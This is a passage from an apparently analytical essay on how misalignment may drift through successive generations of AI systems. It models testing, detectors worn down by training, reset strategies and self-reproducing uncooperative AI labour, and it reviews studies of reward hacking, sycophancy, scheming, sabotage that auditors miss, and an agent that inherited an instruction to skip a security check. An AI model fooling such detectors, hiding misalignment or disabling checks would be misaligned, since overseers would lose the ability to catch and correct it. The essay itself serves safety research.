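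The participants also disagreed about whether statistical tests could support such a guarantee. One objected that tests become less reliable when the context changes. The statistician replied that not all tests assume identical, independent samples, and that it doesn't take 10^100 samples to show that two averages are within 0.01 of each other with a 10^−100 chance of error. A standard inequality supports the second point, since it shows that about 1.2 million independent measurements on a scale from 0 to 1 are enough to estimate one average to within 0.01 with that chance of error. But an uncertainty of 0.01 is far too large when the chance of failure has to stay below one in a billion.

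### Failures with a shared cause

Another objection to Yudkowsky's argument was that failures in successive modifications can't be independent, because they all depend on whether the program's design has a flaw in how it modifies itself. If so, ten good generations are evidence against a flaw that causes frequent failures, but only weak evidence against one that causes rare failures.

Suppose that T is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000,000, depending on whether the design has a serious flaw. The chance of failure in the first generation is about 5%. After 10 generations without a failure, the probability of a flaw is 26%, and the chance of failure in the next generation is 2.6%. After 50 generations without a failure, the chance of failure in the next generation is about 0.05%. This chance falls because flawed lineages fail early and make up a shrinking share of the survivors, not because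 any lineage becomes safer. It can't fall below one in a million, which is the chance that a lineage with a sound design fails in any given generation.

Independence can also help. In a separate discussion of long-run AI risk, a critic suggested dividing an AI's resources among several largely uncorrelated agents, so that the others could contain one that went wrong. If three agents fail independently, each in 1% of generations, two or more fail together in about one generation in 3,400. If a tenth of each agent's failures came from a cause that affects all three, they would fail together in at least one generation in 1,000. The agents therefore need to be prone to different faults, and copies of one model may not be.

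### Why the average lifetime misleads

In the same example, the average of the two possible lifetimes is about 500,000 generations. A developer who put that figure into the survival formula would get a 99.996% chance of lasting 20 generations. The correct method is to calculate the chance of survival for each lifetime and then average the chances. With T = 10 the chance is 12%, and with T = 1,000,000 it is almost 100%, so the average is 56%.

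Replacing the million with a trillion would raise the average lifetime a millionfold but leave the 56% unchanged. Survival over 20 generations depends almost entirely on the probability that T is short. To keep the total risk below 1%, the developer would have to be about 99% sure that T isn't 10, no matter how long the lineage would last otherwise.

The uncertainty about T could easily be this wide, because doubling the noise scale σ cuts the base lifetime from about 500 generations to a handful, and halving it raises the lifetime to more than 500 million. A developer who knew σ only to within a factor of two would miss much of the risk by relying on a best guess of 0.1.

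### What counts as a generation

Developers change their models in steps of very different sizes, from small updates and fine-tuning of existing models to training large new ones. Amodei describes AI's part in this work as a spectrum. At one end, AI speeds up calculations on chips and writes code that filters data, as it has for years. At the other end, a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, which Amodei says AI can't yet do.

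The choice of time step makes little difference if a and σ change with it. Suppose that each generation in the base example consists of four smaller updates, which together correct and add as much error as before. The contraction factor for one update is then the fourth root of 0.8, or 0.946, and its noise scale is 0.054. The long-run spread is still 0.167 and the exponent is still 4.5. The lineage lasts a few times as many updates, but each update is only a quarter of a generation. Its lifetime in full generations falls only somewhat, because it can now also cross the edge partway through a generation.

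Measuring noise over one unit and counting generations in another gives a wrong answer. A developer who measured σ = 0.1 between major models and then counted every small update as a generation would expect four times as many chances to fail as there are. The opposite mistake, measuring the noise of small updates and counting only major models, makes a lineage look much safer than it is.

Yudkowsky's billion modifications were changes that a program makes to its own code, perhaps very quickly. At one generation every 60 days, a billion generations would take about 160 million years. For lineages of separately trained models, the relevant number of generations is more likely to be in the tens or hundreds, unless AI makes generations far shorter.

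### Generations and calendar time

The lifetime in years is T multiplied by the average time between generations, so a rule that slows development lengthens the lifetime even if T stays the same. Amodei proposed such a rule in November 2026, and the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes it in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic is trying a shorter version on its own and will wait 14 days before using its most advanced models to improve later ones.

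Häggström thinks this is far too little. He supposes that people would lose control after six more generations and that no progress happens during the waits, so six 14-day waits would give 84 days of extra time. The same calculation for the proposed law gives 12 to 18 months.

The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects shorter delays than Häggström does. His group, the AI Futures Project, modelled a 60 to 90 day wait that begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. In the median case, it delays the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait throughout the same period delays them by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively. These delays are probably shorter than Häggström's because people and older models keep working during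 a wait, and several new models can be waiting at the same time.

Overlapping waits still slow a lineage down. If a company finishes a new model every 10 days but must wait 60 days before using each one, every new model has a parent at least 60 days older. The company produces 36 models a year, but no chain of descent grows by more than six generations in that time. With a 90-day wait the limit is four, and with a 14-day wait it is 26. These limits assume the rule covers every model in the chain. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a series of small improvements could add generations that the rule doesn't slow.

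How much a wait reduces the yearly risk depends on how long a generation takes without it. The table uses the base lifetime of 500 generations and adds the whole wait to the building time. The building times are illustrations, not estimates for any company.

| Time to build a successor | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.4% a year | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 180 days | 0.41% a year | 0.38% | 0.30% | 0.27% |

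A 90-day wait cuts the yearly risk by three quarters if building a successor takes a month, but only by a third if it takes six months. The wait therefore helps most when AI systems produce successors very quickly, which is the situation Amodei wants to prevent.

However, the yearly risk can be the wrong measure. If developers plan to continue until they reach a certain level of capability, and this takes 20 generations with or without the rule, waiting postpones the risk without reducing it. The total risk falls only if people use the extra time to lower the noise or improve the correction.

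The total chance of escape could even rise if developers respond by making larger changes in each generation. Suppose they combine two generations into one, so that the new model takes on the random errors of both, but the single handover corrects inherited error only as much as one handover did before. The variance of the noise doubles, which halves the exponent in the base example from 4.5 to 2.25. The lineage then has half as many generations to survive, but its expected lifetime falls from about 500 generations to several dozen.

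## How testing, rejection and resetting change the lifetime

In the calculations so far, every successor takes over from its predecessor, however far its aims have moved. Developers can instead test each successor first, reject it if it fails and train another from the same predecessor.

### A test before each succession

Suppose a test catches a share p of the successors that have left the basin. A failed successor then takes over only if the test misses it, so the failure chance per generation falls from h to about h(1 − p) and the expected lifetime T grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, the lifetime rises from about 500 generations (a = 0.8, σ = 0.1 and R = 0.5) to about 5,000. These numbers and those below are illustrations, not estimates for real AI systems.

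With Gaussian noise, cutting σ from 0.1 to about 0.082 would have the same effect. With a cubic tail, developers would have to cut the noise by more than half. Testing is therefore much more useful, relative to reducing training noise, if rare large errors cause most failures.

False alarms reduce the gain. If the test also rejects a share f of sound successors, developers need more attempts per generation, and each attempt is another chance for a failed successor to pass. The failure chance is then about h(1 − p)/(1 − f). With p = 0.9, the test lengthens the lifetime fivefold if f = 0.5 but doesn't lengthen it at all if f = 0.9.

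The formula also assumes that failed successors are rare. If a flaw in the predecessor ruins 90% of its successors, and developers keep training new ones until one passes a test with p = 0.9 and no false alarms, the one that passes has a 47% chance of being a failure. A milder version of this problem affects sound lineages. In the base example, the predecessor of a system at the edge has an average error of 0.4, and a second attempt from there has a 3.6% chance of failing, compared with 0.2% for a typical generation. Going back to an earlier ancestor after a rejection would be safer than trying again from the same predecessor.

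Tests may catch fewer than 90% of deliberate faults. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors identified 22% of sabotage mechanisms on average and the best AI auditor identified 37%, with half credit for partial identifications. A test with a 37% catch rate would lengthen the lifetime by a factor of only 1.6.

### Tests that miss the same failures

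Two independent tests that each miss 10% of failures together miss 1%, which would make the lifetime a hundred times longer than with no testing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail under the same conditions, in which case ten safeguards are no better than one.

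Most real tests fall between these two cases. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) shows that the joint miss rate of two equally good auditors rises linearly with the correlation between their misses. If each auditor misses a share m of cases and the correlation is ρ, the share that both miss is m² + ρm(1 − m). The table uses m = 0.1.

| Correlation between misses | Share that both tests miss | Lifetime grows by a factor of |
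|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 36 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 18 |
| 0.77 | 7.9% | 13 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 |

The value 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found that average correlation between the forecasting errors of models from three developers. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Because the number measures forecasting errors, it only suggests how correlated AI auditors' failures to detect misalignment might be. If those failures were as correlated, a second AI auditor would catch very little that the first missed.

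Better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities improve. Using auditors with different training and tools should help, but even auditors with nothing in common can miss the same hard cases.

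Failures that every test misses limit the lifetime, however many tests developers add. If every test misses the same 5% of failures, h can't fall below a twentieth of its original value, and the base lineage lasts at most about 10,000 generations. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven general ways of failing and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. Their analysis was theoretical, so it doesn't give a value for ρ.

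### Limits on the size of a change

It may be easier to measure how much a successor differs from its predecessor than how far either is from the intended aims. Rejecting large changes truncates the noise, and if the kicks are capped low enough, exit is impossible. But limiting the difference between successive systems is not the same as capping the kick, because correction offsets part of an outward kick. If the predecessor is at 0.4, correction brings its successors to an average of 0.32, so a successor at 0.5 has received a kick of 0.18 even though it differs from its predecessor by only 0.1.

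On the most likely path out of the basin, the error grows from 0.256 to 0.32, 0.4 and finally 0.5, so none of these steps is larger than 0.1. A rule that rejected every change above 0.1 would allow them all, but would reject 32% of successors at the centre of the basin, where the changes are harmless. A tighter limit would still not prevent escape, since a lineage can move 0.5 in ten steps of 0.05.

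Such a rule does protect against single large jumps, which matter most under heavy-tailed noise, but it has to be reliable. If it misses a tenth of the jumps, the wait for one that gets through is only ten times longer, and halving σ still lengthens the lifetime only about eightfold. Comparing each successor with a fixed ancestor instead of its immediate predecessor would stop small steps from adding up, if the comparison detects the differences that matter.

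### Keeping the total risk finite

A test with a fixed p lowers h but keeps it constant from one generation to the next, so a lineage that goes on long enough still fails. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the test stricter each time. It builds on the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful, but replaces the proof with a statistical test on fresh data. The permitted chance of wrongly adopting a change at the kth test is δ/[k(k + 1)]. These chances add up to δ over an unlimited number of tests, so with δ = 5%, the chance of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%.

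A stricter error level also makes a test reject more good changes. In one calculation, a test limited to 512 observations accepts a modest real improvement 29% of the time at the usual 5% error level, but less than 5% of the time at the stricter level set for the tenth test.

Wu and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulated sequences of 40 proposed changes to a small numerical program. At one of two accuracy settings, a quick screening test alone accepted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5% of the sequences. Their method accepted none but needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test after the screening also accepted none and needed slightly fewer evaluations than their method, so this experiment supports careful testing more than it supports the shrinking error levels.

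Their guarantee covers only a chosen score, so a lineage could keep improving its score while its aims drift. The guarantee also requires that no change can alter the evaluator, which would be hard to ensure in a lineage where each system helps write the tests for the next.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, proves a general conflict between safety and progress when a test sorts changes by features that safe and unsafe ones can share. If the permitted error falls fast enough, such as 1/k² at step k, the test eventually rejects almost everything, and the expected number of improvements it accepts is finite. If the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the error rates over a million steps add up to 1, the best possible test accepts only about 87 improvements.

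The conflict is less severe over a short run of generations. Keeping the risk to 1% over 100 generations requires a lifetime of about 10,000 generations, 20 times the base example. With bell curves three standard deviations apart, a test can achieve this and pass 90% of sound successors. With curves one standard deviation apart, it would pass only 1.4% of them, so developers would have to train about 70 candidates in each generation. How well the test separates good systems from bad ones therefore matters far more than where developers set the threshold.

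Scrivens's proposed solution is a test that accepts only changes that can be proved safe. The simplest version starts from a system known to be safe, measures its margin of safety, and accepts any change too small to use up that margin. Scrivens tried this on adjustments to GPT-2, a small language model, and the test accepted 35% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, assuming the estimates of the model's sensitivity to change were correct. To apply the method to alignment, developers would need a mathematical definition of acceptable aims, which nobody has.

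### Selection in a population of agents

Testing can also change which systems have descendants. In the population simulation by Clymer and colleagues, this slows drift without anyone trying to make systems more stable. Each agent has its own drift probability, the chance that it becomes misaligned at each step. Some agents are undetectable, so they stay in the population after becoming misaligned. Each agent that is caught is replaced by an aligned one, which takes its drift probability and detectability from agents in the current population.

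Testing soon catches agents that drift quickly, so the replacements increasingly resemble agents that drift slowly. After 10 steps, most remaining agents take more than 10 steps to drift, and after 20 steps, most take more than 20. The average time to drift therefore rises linearly with the number of steps.

The logarithmic fall in alignment follows from this. If the average time to drift after n steps is about n, then roughly 1/n of the aligned agents drift at the next step. The sum of 1/n grows like the logarithm of n. The population therefore loses about as much alignment between steps 10 and 20 as between 20 and 40, or 40 and 80, though only the undetectable part of that loss lasts.

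This result depends on some agents starting with drift probabilities very close to zero. If the lowest drift probability in the starting population were 1%, selection could never bring the average below 1%. When Clymer and colleagues started with fewer slow-drifting agents, the time to drift still rose in a straight line, but more slowly, and much more undetectable misalignment built up before the rate levelled off.

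For AI lineages, the drift probability corresponds to h. Selection can lower the average h if systems pass their h on to their successors and developers run enough lineages to compare. A developer with a single lineage doesn't get this benefit, because they can detect a high h only after the lineage has failed.

### Correction that wears out the detector

The second model from Clymer and colleagues describes training instead of replacement. It has four adjustable numbers: capability, alignment, detector bias and detector variance. Training increases the sum of capability and the detector's reading of alignment, and a small random penalty occasionally pushes alignment down. The reading is alignment plus bias, multiplied by a noisy factor that averages 1, and the result is capped at 1. If alignment is 0.8 and the bias is 0.1, the reading averages about 0.9.

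Because the reading can't exceed 1, noise lowers it on average even for a perfectly aligned model. Training can offset this drop by increasing the detector's bias, so the detector gradually overestimates alignment more. Alignment can then fall without lowering the reading, and the small pushes against alignment accumulate.

Alignment can still fall when the detector has no noise. The detector's reading depends only on the sum of alignment and bias, so plain gradient descent increases both equally whenever the reading is too low. Suppose both start at their ideal values, 1 and 0, and a random push lowers alignment by 0.02. Training restores the reading by adding 0.01 to alignment and 0.01 to the bias. After ten such pushes and corrections, alignment is 0.9 and the bias is 0.1, but the reading is still 1.

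The outcome changes if fooling the detector makes the model less capable. A detector might rely on internal representations that the model also needs for writing code, so distorting them would hurt its performance. Clymer and colleagues represent this with a penalty on the bias. Alignment then no longer falls to zero, and stays high if the penalty is large enough.

In the lifetime formula, p falls as a detector becomes less effective. If its miss rate starts at 10% and grows by a tenth of its value each generation, the detector misses almost everything after 24 generations, and h returns almost to its untested value. Developers can slow this decline by using some tests only to reject finished models, never to train them. Rejection still favours models that happen to pass the test despite being misaligned, but much more weakly than thousands of training updates would.

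Clymer and colleagues guess that the drift hypothesis is either wrong or harmless. To drift past selection, a system has to become misaligned and hide it, which, like alignment, is a narrow target. Drift would lead there only if there were far more ways to be secretly misaligned than aligned, and if training could get there without losing performance along the way. They see no evidence of the first condition in current language models, and the second might fail because fooling detectors could reduce performance. If drift does happen, selection may make it too slow to matter. Their own small fine-tuning test was inconclusive, and they also worry that models may get better at hiding misalignment and that longer training and memories may speed up drift.

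### Two competing pools of AI labour

In EleutherAI's model of cooperative and uncooperative AI labour, misaligned systems help produce more misaligned systems, a possibility that both of the models above leave out. Uncooperative labour makes future systems harder to oversee and correct, and those systems tend to do the same to their successors. The model classifies labour by task, so one AI system can contribute both kinds.

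The pools of cooperative and uncooperative AI labour each reproduce themselves, at equal rates in the central estimate. About 6% of what cooperative labour produces accidentally ends up in the uncooperative pool. People and cooperative systems find and fix some of the uncooperative output, while uncooperative systems work on evading detection. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour rather than in years, so faster development brings the same changes sooner.

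EleutherAI starts the uncooperative share at 5%, based on an observed misbehaviour rate of 2.5% and the assumption that monitoring catches half of all misbehaviour. The share then rises and settles at about 25%, where gains and losses balance. For every 100 units of AI labour at that level, the 25 uncooperative units reproduce themselves and the 75 cooperative ones produce about 4.6 more uncooperative units. Fixes stop about 19% of these 29.6 units, which leaves 24. Fixes also destroy about 4 units of labour outright, so 24 of the remaining 96 units are uncooperative, or 25%.

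Any one of these changes would bring the long-run share below EleutherAI's high-risk line of 10%:

| Change from the central estimate | Size needed |
|---|---|
| Less leakage from cooperative AI labour | about half |
| Slower reproduction of uncooperative labour | about 30% slower |
| More monitoring | about 3 times as much |
| Faster fixing of known problems | about 6 times as fast |

Even extremely fast fixing leaves about 8% of the labour uncooperative, because developers can only fix problems they have found. Changing the starting share or the quality of human work makes no lasting difference, since human labour becomes a negligible part of the total. If uncooperative labour reproduces only about 4% faster than cooperative labour, with everything else at its central value, the uncooperative share has no balance point below 100%.

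The inputs are too uncertain for the 25% to serve as a forecast. EleutherAI assumes that all present misbehaviour reproduces itself, an assumption it says is false today but expects to become more accurate. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the uncooperative share would settle at around 1.5%. When EleutherAI drew the uncertain inputs at random, 35% of the resulting futures stayed below the 10% line. Observed misbehaviour gave only partial warning, because for every good future there was a bad one whose observed rate of misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good one's.

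Random variation in leakage and reproduction rates is the closest the model comes to noise-driven escape, and it makes the results worse. When EleutherAI let these rates vary over time, the proportion of futures below 10% fell from 35% to 29% with moderate light-tailed variation and to 25% with moderate heavy-tailed variation. This happens because bad periods can cause a permanent loss of control, while good periods add little safety.

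A share of labour can't be converted into a lineage's expected lifetime. Suppose, in a simpler case, that each generation 0.2% of aligned lineages leave the basin and developers bring back 0.6% of those outside. The share of lineages outside settles at 25%, and a lineage lasts 500 generations on average before its first exit. If both rates were ten times higher, the share would still be 25%, but the expected lifetime would be only 50 generations. The share can therefore be stable even when exits are frequent, and whether those exits matter depends on how much harm a lineage does before developers bring it back.

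### Returning to a stored reference

Developers could also stop errors from building up by returning to a stored original. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a detailed specification of values for millions of years or more without losing any information. A simple method is to keep several copies and restore any that disagree with the majority. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of corruption between checks, the majority of nine copies is wrong about once in 80 million checks. Storing the copies in different places protects them from local disasters.

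Even if developers store the original aims perfectly, each new system still has to learn them, and training adds a fresh error every time. Resetting removes the error inherited from earlier generations but leaves σ unchanged. The table shows the effect in the base example, assuming the stored original has zero error and developers can return a system's aims to it while keeping what the lineage has learned about everything else.

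| Return to the original | Expected lifetime in generations |
|---|---|
| Never | somewhat over 500 |
| Every 5 generations | at least 1,600 |
| Every 3 generations | at least 5,200 |
| Every 2 generations | at least 20,000 |
| Every generation | 1.7 million |

Resetting is especially useful for errors that nothing else corrects. With no pull, R = 1 and σ = 0.1, a lineage lasts about 100 generations, but resetting it to the original every ten generations raises this to at least 3,200. Resetting hardly helps against heavy-tailed noise, where a single large kick is enough to push the lineage out of the basin.

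It may not be possible to restore an AI system's old aims while keeping its new knowledge. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that error correction protects stored data but doesn't prevent changes that come from processing new data correctly. If a system's values are spread through its other habits of thought, as people's seem to be, learning about the world could change those values. The paper proposes resetting systems often to a well-tested state and having copies that have seen less new data supervise those that need to learn more.

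The stored aims also need interpretation. A rule to "preserve democracy" doesn't settle what counts as democracy in a society its writers never imagined. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests storing a whole mind that understands the aims, and starting a fresh copy for each difficult question. Each copy begins from the same point, so a mistake in one judgement doesn't pass to the next. But the copy has to learn about the new situation before judging it, and the order or wording of the information might affect its answer.

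Starting several copies with different summaries and taking a majority vote would remove much of this random variation. If each of nine copies had an independent 10% chance of misreading the aims, the majority would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time, but if the same ambiguity had a 10% chance of misleading all nine together, the vote would be wrong 10% of the time. The copies share every feature of the original mind, so they can share blind spots, just as tests can. This problem probably gets worse as the world becomes less like the one the mind was stored in.

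Interpretation can therefore still drift, but the errors follow changes in the world instead of building up from one copy to the next, as they do when each system copies its predecessor. They would build up again if each judge relied on earlier judges' rulings, as courts do with precedent. An institution could avoid hard cases by refusing to consider new ideas or by halting technological progress, both of which *AGI and Lock-in* discusses, but a lineage that exists to produce better systems can't do either and still serve its purpose.

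*AGI and Lock-in* also assumes that people have already built an aligned system to store, and that the testers are at least as capable as the systems they test. The second condition is easy to meet if the institution never improves its AI. But if each generation is more capable than the last, the stored original becomes steadily less able to test its descendants. The paper suggests making each step small and having many copies of the weaker system check the stronger one, which again works only to the extent that the copies don't all make the same mistakes.

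## What experiments show about the pull and the noise

Nobody appears to have measured the contraction factor a or the noise scale σ in a lineage of AI systems that build their own successors. But experiments that train chains of models on each other's outputs give some evidence about the pull, and experiments that repeat the same training with different random seeds give some about the noise.

### Model collapse

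The best-known chains had very little pull. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reviews their history. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that generative models lose quality and diversity when each trains on the previous one's outputs, an effect known as model collapse. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that adding real data to the synthetic data can prevent it.

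Fresh real data can keep sampling errors from accumulating without limit. Suppose each model learns only the average of some quantity, from 1,000 samples that its predecessor produced. The true average is 0 and the samples have a standard deviation of 1. Each model typically makes a sampling error of about 0.032, and nothing pulls the average back, so a = 1. After 100 generations, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of 0.32. If a fifth of each generation's samples are instead fresh real data, they pull the average a fifth of the way back to 0, so a = 0.8. The standard deviation of the accumulated error then levels off at 0.053.

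Keeping all the old data also limits drift. If each model trains on the original data plus everything its predecessors produced, the error from the nth batch is weighted by only 1/n. The squares of these weights add up to at most 1.64, so the spread never exceeds 0.041. Nothing pulls the error back, but the noise shrinks quickly enough that the drift levels off.

A later theoretical paper, *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025), adds human choice to retraining. A person picks one of K candidate outputs, and the next model trains on such choices mixed with a share α of fixed reference data. If α is above 1 − 1/K (more than half with two candidates, more than three quarters with four), retraining always shrinks the distance to a single resting point. Without any reference data, the chain of models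 still converges, but small changes in what people reward can change where it ends up.

Fresh data therefore pulls the lineage towards a resting point, but where that point lies depends on the data and on the people's choices. If they prefer flattery, the data pulls towards a model that flatters them.

### Seeded traits over repeated fine-tuning

Roe and colleagues measured the pull on particular traits. They used small datasets to give each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness, superstition about luck, and a form of misalignment that showed up as reckless financial advice. Each model then generated training data for the next. In the main design, every new model started from the original, so only the data carried the trait forward. Another AI model scored the answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplifying if its score in the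 fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the first seeded model's.

Traits mostly decayed or held steady. When the models trained on documents rather than chat answers, traits grew in 12 of 270 runs (about 4%). Small changes in the amount of data could reverse the result. In one chat experiment, superstition grew when the first model had 24 seed examples, but with 26 it decayed to almost nothing by the sixth cycle.

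With preference training, however, traits grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes until they reached an extreme. Each cycle continued from the previous model and trained it to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. When each cycle restarted from the original model instead, traits grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and they stopped growing after the second cycle.

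| Training | What happened to the trait | Contraction factor a |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, restarting each cycle | usually decayed | below 1 |
| Imitation with more data | held steady, in some runs for 20 cycles | close to 1 |
| Imitation, rare runs with little data | grew | above 1 for a time |
| Preference training, continuing each cycle | grew, sometimes to an extreme | above 1 until the score levelled off |
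| Preference training, restarting each cycle | mostly held steady or decayed | about 1 or below |

A score could hold steady for 20 cycles if a is very close to 1 or if the trait has a second resting point at a high level. With a = 0.95, only 36% of the trait would remain after 20 cycles, and with a = 0.99, 82% would remain. Repeated runs could separate these explanations, because scores would drift apart if a = 1 and stay together around a resting point. The results also suggest a trade-off, since more data lets each model copy its predecessor more faithfully, which probably reduces the noise but also weakens the pull.

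Preference training gives a value above 1, rather than just a constant push, because its effect depends on the inherited trait. If the latest model answered exactly like the original, the answer pairs would contain no consistent preference to learn. Continuing from the previous model was not enough by itself to cause growth. Roe and colleagues reran cases in which hopelessness had grown under imitation. It grew again in 16 of 30 runs that continued from the previous model and in 20 of 30 that restarted.

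Amplified traits often damaged the model. One superstitious model trained by imitation ended up answering almost entirely in lucky emoji, which any developer would notice. Preference-trained models mostly stayed coherent, although their sentences became shorter. Roe and colleagues therefore consider repeated preference training the most worrying case, especially if users reward a trait such as sycophancy. They suggest limiting how many rounds build on each other, although a restart also discards any useful changes from earlier rounds.

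A trait that decays towards the original model's level is moving towards alignment only if the original model was aligned. If the researchers had started from a misaligned model and seeded it with good behaviour, the same process would presumably have erased the good behaviour. The decay came from imperfect copying and repeated restarts. It also doesn't test Christiano's argument, because none of these models was trying to work out what its overseer wanted.

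### When chance decides between growth and decay

Roe and colleagues also reran settings that had produced amplification, changing only the random seeds. Amplification recurred in 43 of 170 reruns when they kept the same first seeded model, but in only 1 of 170 when they retrained that model too.

The difference probably comes from how abruptly a trait appears. It took 14 seed examples to reach a 5% level of hopelessness, 16 to reach 40%, and 18 to pass 80%. A retrained first model could therefore easily end up with almost none of the trait to amplify.

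Even with the same first model, later random draws determined whether hopelessness grew or faded. A lineage near the edge of a basin would behave this way, because small random changes could push it in either direction. The evidence for an edge is only suggestive, because the reruns covered only settings that had already shown amplification once. If the first result was partly luck, this selection would also make amplification look less repeatable.

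### Some traits shrink and others grow

The value of *a* can differ between kinds of misbehaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) took models that had learned to misbehave and trained them to be consistent with themselves, for instance across several answers to the same question. The experiments cover one generation rather than a lineage, but they include 602 runs, seven training methods and four kinds of misbehaviour.

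| Misbehaviour | Share of runs in which it decreased |
|---|---|
| Broad misalignment after training on narrow bad examples | 72% |
| Reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 63% |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in data | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that training for consistency removes brittle behaviour and strengthens coherent behaviour. Reward hacking took many forms, while sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of agreement and praise. Training on a model's own answers without selecting among them reduced sycophancy by 0.7 percentage points, so selection seems to have caused at least part of the growth in sycophancy.

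They expect scheming, in which a model hides its aims and works against its developers, to be coherent too, but they did not test it. If they are right, this kind of training could amplify one of the most dangerous traits while reducing others. A developer who averaged over all four traits in the table would conclude that the pull was working, even though errors in one direction were growing.

Some of the change was also a push in one direction. On a separate test of compliance with harmful requests, the models' average score rose from 0.003 before training to 0.113 after, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. An average rise this large points to a bias rather than zero-mean noise alone. The number of runs that rose is weaker evidence, because scores that start so close to zero have little room to fall.

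### Drift during self-improvement

*SAHOO* followed the language model Qwen3-8B through up to 20 cycles of self-improvement on each of 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthful answering. In each cycle, the model appears to revise its work on a task rather than train a successor, so a cycle is a much smaller step than a generation. The paper's drift score combines changes in the meaning, structure, vocabulary and distribution of the model's outputs.

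The average score rose at first and levelled off after three to five cycles. A lineage with a steady pull would show the same pattern, because its errors spread for a few generations before they settle. But results varied widely between tasks, and drift was still trending upwards in 68 of the 189.

The safety margin is also smaller than it appears from the averages. The drift scores had a standard deviation of 0.12, so the critical level of 0.44 was less than one standard deviation above the mean. If the scores followed a Gaussian distribution, about a fifth of them would be above the critical level. One rule ended a run once the drift score passed its threshold, which could have hidden the largest drifts.

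For the 16 tasks that did not settle, the paper reports that drift crossed the threshold after 4.5 cycles on average. If the chance of crossing had been small and constant over 20 cycles, the average would have been about 10. The early crossings suggest that some tasks were prone to drift from the start. These figures may be unreliable because the paper gives the share of tasks that settled as both 27.5% and 91.5%.

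A small test by Clymer and colleagues comes closer to measuring aims. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B on ordinary instruction-following examples that neither rewarded nor penalised alignment, then gave it dilemmas between following the law and protecting itself. In one, an AI system must advise on a law requiring off-switches for AI, and can either give an honest technical assessment or exaggerate the dangers to protect its own freedom.

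Llama showed little drift. In GPT-4o-mini, misaligned answers became more common during training and then less common. Clymer and colleagues call the results mixed and inconclusive. The rise and fall could be an error followed by correction or a random fluctuation in the score. Repeating the training with several seeds would help distinguish the two.

Other safety behaviour is less stable. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), two safety-trained versions of Llama 3 complied with none of the harmful requests in a test. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, they complied with 60% and 86%. One apparently harmless round of training can therefore change a model's behaviour greatly. This result doesn't contradict the Llama test by Clymer and colleagues, because refusal of harmful requests may be easier to train away than unwillingness to break the law for self-protection.

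*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment in which a self-modifying agent trained on corrupted tasks added an instruction to skip a security check. Its successors inherited the instruction and kept writing insecure code, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. A system can copy a written instruction exactly, so a is close to 1 for such an error until something removes it. The survey also cites a finding that evidence of repair across successor systems remains limited.

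### How much training runs differ by chance

Repeated training runs give the closest evidence on σ. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two harmless datasets, using five random seeds for each combination, and then tested them on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

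The range of five Gaussian draws averages 2.3 standard deviations, so these figures suggest a σ of about 0.04. That estimate includes some randomness from sampling the models' text, and most of the other cases varied less. Fine-tuning also made every model substantially more harmful with every seed, so part of the change was again a shared push.

The push was much weaker when Fraser and colleagues trained a model on its own answers to the same questions. Experiments with chains of models that learn only from each other may therefore underestimate how much a lineage changes when its developers keep adding new material.

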